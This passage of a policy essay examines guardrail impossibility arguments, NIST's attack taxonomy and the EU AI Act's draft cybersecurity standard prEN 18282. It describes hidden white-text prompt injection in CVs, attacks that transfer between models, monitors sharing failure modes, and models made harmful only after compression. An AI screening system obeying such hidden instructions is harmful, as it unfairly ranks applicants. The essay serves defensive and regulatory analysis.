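2. Pick a number $n$. For a forbidden prompt $x$, let $T_\Pi$ be the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many algorithms have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
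3. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of $T_\Pi$. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large $n$ the program is shorter than $n$ bits.
4. If this program ever output a prompt, a short algorithm would have produced something that supposedly only long algorithms can produce. So the checker never accepts such a proof, even where the statement is true.

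Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of algorithms that output a prompt, and a guardrail can work without verifying it. For example, a guardrail can block a request for bomb-making instructions without computing the shortest program that would print the request. A policy that forbids every prompt is a counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion, because the theorem still holds for this policy but no prompt can evade it.

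The version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has another problem. If short algorithms can output every forbidden prompt, $T_\Pi$ is false for all those prompts. The proof counts this case as a success because the checker doesn't verify $T_\Pi$, although the theorem is supposed to guarantee a true statement.

This case can easily arise. The search program has to contain the checker, and Vassilev counts safety classifiers as checkers. A classifier with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits, whereas a prompt of a million tokens (about four million characters) takes roughly 32 million bits. So $n$ would have to be far larger than any prompt, and an algorithm that prints a prompt is barely longer than the prompt itself.

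*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), a later paper that cites Vassilev, uses similar reasoning to reach the narrower conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, though individual cases may still have proofs. This result limits what a verifier can certify, but doesn't give an attacker a prompt that works.

Every useful guardrail may still have some prompt that gets past it. Vassilev's informal argument for this is better than the theorem. Guardrails have to interpret human language, which is ambiguous. A request to show how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording may not show which. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues are also stronger evidence than the theorem, at least about the 12 defences they tested.

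NIST concludes from the proof that red teams should constantly look for new adversarial prompts, developers should keep updating guardrails against them, and organisations should plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. This advice would be just as sensible without the theorem. Whether defenders can make attacks that expensive is an empirical question.

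### The comparison with ordinary software

Ordinary software has no universal guarantee either. Rice's theorem applies to it at least as directly as to chatbots, so no scanner can recognise all possible malware. Yet software security standards have existed for decades, and NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue doesn't require agencies to prove their software has no flaws. So the lack of a universal guarantee doesn't by itself show that a field is too immature for standards.

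If a program fails to check the length of an input, an engineer can usually find the faulty code, correct it and confirm that the flaw is gone. But when a model misreads a stop sign, the error comes from the same parameters that produce its correct answers, so there is no single line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model on the stickers that fooled it, but other stickers may still fool it. Vassilev told NIST that you "likely can't patch" a language model once and expect it to stay secure.

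Attacks also spread more easily between models than between ordinary software products, where a flaw mostly affects products that share the faulty code. Adversarial examples often work on models that the attacker has never seen, and Vassilev and colleagues report evidence that this happens because separately trained models learn overlapping decision boundaries. An attacker can develop a prompt on a freely downloadable model and then use it on a commercial one. Adding a second model as a monitor may help less than hoped, because it can fail on the same inputs as the first.

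Test results can be less reliable too. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with less precision so that it can run on a phone. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can exploit this by making a language model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after compression, so testing only the original would miss the problem.

Vassilev argues that finding and exploiting unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state, while the richness of human language gives people attacking language models endless ways to hide what they want. This difference may be shrinking, because AI tools can now search code for flaws, which reduces the resources that conventional attacks require.

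These practical problems are a better reason than any impossibility theorem to call the field immature, because better tests and more reliable repairs could make it more mature, while a valid impossibility theorem would remain true regardless.

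## How the EU would write these defences into a standard

The EU has made protection against these attacks a legal duty, although the field is still immature. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The Act classifies some systems, such as software that filters job applications, as high-risk because they could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, is responsible for meeting the requirement.

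The Act requires the provider, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Apart from model flaws, this list closely matches NIST's classes for predictive AI. The list doesn't mention prompt injection, but the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which arguably covers hidden instructions.

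The measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, take this to mean that the Act doesn't expect complete resistance to attack. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's approach to the safety-regulation principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. A developer can't tell from either reading whether a defence that stops 90% of attacks is good enough.

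### From legal duty to harmonised standard

EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards. The Commission outlined the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act it works like this:

1. The Commission requests a standard. In May 2023 it sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
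2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes a draft. The national members then comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
4. From then on, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers.

The Act is binding, but the standard is optional. A provider that meets Article 15(5) in some other way has to justify its own methods. Many providers will probably prefer the standard, and *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that harmonised standards will become "central sources for establishing conformity". Despite the presumption of conformity, national authorities can investigate a system that follows the standard, and can conclude that the standard itself has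 shortcomings.

EN 18286, an AI standard, has already completed all four steps. It covers quality management, the procedures by which a provider organises its work. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following EN 18286 gives no presumption about resilience to attack, which CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is meant to cover.

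Another document, ETSI EN 304 223, is easy to confuse with it. ETSI is a third European standards organisation, and its standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. But the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, and the ETSI standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. A provider could still use it, like NIST's taxonomy, as a source of good practice.

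Some providers may not need prEN 18282 either. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, has its own cybersecurity requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act so that a high-risk system that fulfils those requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.

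### When the duty applies and where the draft stands

The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this delay as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

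| Type of high-risk system | Date on which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duty will apply on these dates even if prEN 18282 is unfinished. CEN-CENELEC opened the draft to public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026. The standards catalogue still lists it at the enquiry stage and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The quality management standard took about two and a half months from publication to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18282 could give a presumption of conformity from about the end of March 2027, eight months before the first group of providers needs it. Given the two missed deadlines, this may be optimistic.

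Some of the steps that save time may lower the standards' quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if they pass the enquiry. The committee then leaves any comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a researcher who pointed out in June that one of its tests was too weak may have to wait until the second edition for a fix. The process is also hard to follow from outside. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to improve transparency.

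### What the draft contains

The free sample of the draft includes the introduction, the scope (clause 1), a note that there are no normative references (clause 2) and most of the definitions (clause 3). The requirements, in clauses 5 to 12, are only in the paid version, which costs at least €149.80 according to the German catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The table of contents is free, and it shows how the requirements fit together.

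A provider would first describe the system's circumstances and assets, then identify vulnerabilities and threats, and then work out which risks matter and which it can accept (clauses 6 to 9). Clause 10 covers measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with separate headings under each for preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. "Controlling" here means limiting the consequences of an attack over time, which resembles NIST's advice to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

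Clause 11 covers testing, with headings that include poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, red-teaming and the lifecycle events that should trigger a new test. Another heading is "Attacker knowledge assumptions", so the committee has at least considered the difference between white-box and black-box attackers. The clause ends with acceptance criteria, and clause 12 sets out what the provider must document.

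Threats specific to generative AI have their own heading, but the text under it can't be much longer than a page and lacks the five-part structure of the other attack classes. This is a weakness, because defences against prompt injection have done worst under adaptive attack.

The committee acknowledges in the introduction that techniques "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC also state that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks and that nobody can eliminate all the risks.

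Yet the scope clause calls for "objective criteria" to decide whether a given solution adequately achieves its goal. These statements are compatible if the criteria specify the evidence required rather than demand absolute security. For instance, a criterion could require that an attacker who knows the defence and has a fixed amount of computing power succeeds in less than a stated share of attempts. Two testers could then agree on whether a system had passed, even though a stronger attacker might still break it.

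The draft may not contain criteria this specific. Its acceptance criteria begin on page 39, but so do the documentation clause and two other parts of the testing clause. The criteria can therefore fill a few paragraphs at most, which is probably too little to set separate limits for each kind of attack. More likely, the provider sets its own limits and explains them.

### A CV-screening system under both regimes

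Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems typically work. The software extracts text from each CV, converts it into a form it can compare with the job description, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

A job applicant adds white text on a white background to a CV, telling the screening software to rank them first. The recruiter does not see the instruction, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text. If a language model scores the CV, both NIST's taxonomy and the EU draft classify this as indirect prompt injection, which they define in very similar terms.

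Hidden text can also fool a simpler system that only compares words. Suppose the job description mentions Python, SQL and statistics, and the applicant's CV mentions Python and teaching. Counting one for each word present, in the order Python, SQL, statistics, teaching, the job becomes $(1,1,1,0)$ and the CV $(1,0,0,1)$. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.41$$

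If the applicant adds "SQL" and "statistics" in white type, the CV becomes $(1,1,1,1)$ and the similarity rises to

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3}\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.87$$

A prompt injection detector would find no instruction here. NIST would class this attack as evasion. The EU draft's definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation", which fits two extra words but perhaps not a hidden page of text. The draft's broader definition of model evasion would cover both.

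In the United States, the NIST taxonomy would help the company identify the attack, but NIST would not require the company to use the taxonomy. Employment law or a contract might still apply, and a federal agency that used the software would need controls from NIST's catalogue.

In the EU, the company will have to comply with Article 15(5) from 2 December 2027, wherever it is headquartered. It can't pass this duty on to the developer of the language model inside its product. Punzi and colleagues point out that the company that builds the high-risk system is responsible even when the model's developer withholds technical information the company needs. For recruitment systems, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. If an authority later finds a breach, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever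 is lower).

The draft's five kinds of measure could look like this for hidden text:

| Kind of measure | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Give the model only the text that a person can see on the page |
| Detect | Compare the visible text with all the text in the file |
| Respond | Set the application aside for a recruiter to read |
| Resolve | Correct the text extraction and score the affected applicants again |
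| Control | Score each CV separately, so that one applicant can't lower another's score |

Here the company could meet an objective criterion. Let $S(c)$ be the score of a CV $c$, and let $c + h$ be the same CV with hidden text $h$. The requirement is that

$$S(c+h) = S(c) \quad \text{for every } h$$

If the software reliably drops hidden text before scoring, this holds however easily the model can be manipulated, assuming the model always gives the same input the same score. The company only has to check the text extraction, which is ordinary software.

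But the applicant could write the manipulative sentence in normal type, under "Interests". The company can't require that visible text leave the score unchanged, since a CV is supposed to affect the score, so it would have to rely on testing. If it tried 300 manipulated CVs and none succeeded, it could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 1%, but only for manipulations like the ones it sampled. That bound wouldn't apply to an applicant who studies the system and adapts.

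### Whether a standard is premature

The case against writing a standard now goes roughly as follows:

1. Most defences against these attacks have no guarantee.
2. A presumption of conformity makes sense only if the standard contains criteria that tests can verify.
3. Nobody can yet set such criteria.
4. Therefore a standard is premature.

NIST's findings support the first step and some of the third, but NIST takes no view on EU law in the taxonomy, whose latest final edition came out more than a year before the European draft. The closest European source is *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which cautioned that some aspects of AI security were still research topics and might not be mature enough for exhaustive standards. In *The risk of unreliable standards*, Casarosa (2024) raised a related worry about the AI Act's reliance on standards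 for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues know the same technical literature but want harmonised standards, together with guidelines and benchmarks, to fill the gaps the Act leaves open.

The Act requires an appropriate level of security, not proof, so the lack of guarantees is a weaker objection than it looks. Randomised smoothing, differential privacy and certified ensembles do give guarantees within stated limits, and a standard could require providers to use them where they fit. They wouldn't help much with a language model that reads CVs, but as the hidden text example shows, a provider can sometimes get a guarantee from the software around the model.

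Standards often prescribe a process, such as identifying threats, testing against them and fixing what fails. But a company can follow every procedure and still sell an AI system that any applicant can manipulate, and Article 15(5) requires the system itself to be resilient. A defender of the standard could argue that it still doesn't need measurable security criteria, because the Commission has already cited one process standard under the AI Act, the one on quality management. That precedent offers limited support because the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, so a standard that describes the right procedures covers exactly what the law demands.

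So the argument depends mostly on whether anyone can set verifiable criteria. A single pass mark for all high-risk systems seems out of reach, because NIST found that results from different papers routinely can't be compared. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes that standards set clear requirements for robustness but let providers select the relevant tests, metrics and thresholds. This makes sense because systems such as image classifiers and CV screeners face very different attacks, but it also lets a provider choose a threshold it already knows it can meet.

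Standards for particular sectors could reduce this problem. A recruitment standard could require that hidden text never changes a score. But Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, want a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. *Lost in Vagueness* calls the attempt to be both generic and sensitive to context "a hardly feasible ambition".

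Waiting for the field to mature might also slow its progress. NIST's remark about formal methods in avionics and cryptography suggests that companies tend to use proofs mainly where regulation requires them. A standard that rewarded certified defences would give companies a reason to pay for them. The analogy is limited, though, because nobody can specify a fair reading of a CV as exactly as they can specify an encryption algorithm.

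Every provider of a recruitment system has to meet Article 15(5) from December 2027, even if the harmonised standard is postponed. Without a standard, each company would have to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and each national authority would have to judge whether it was right. Even a modest standard could improve on that by requiring everyone to consider the same attacks.

The main danger is that providers could meet a process standard through paperwork rather than effective defences. The draft lets a provider replace a technique with an alternative if it can justify the choice in its documentation, and a recruitment company would usually assess its own justification. It could test its software against last year's published prompts, record an attack success rate near zero and claim the presumption of conformity. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with similar test results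 failed against most adaptive attacks.

Such a presumption could also affect people who suffer harm. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* argued from the EU's liability proposals at the time that claims over systems that comply with harmonised standards would become "much more difficult, if not impossible". An applicant who lost a job to someone with hidden text in their CV might then struggle to bring a claim against a company whose product was vulnerable, because its compliance file was complete.

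How serious this danger is depends on the details of clause 11. If the final text requires adaptive attacks, a minimum level of attacker effort and new tests when better attacks appear, a provider would find it much harder to pass with a weak defence. If it only requires the provider to describe the tests it chose, the documentation could be complete even though the white-text attack still works.
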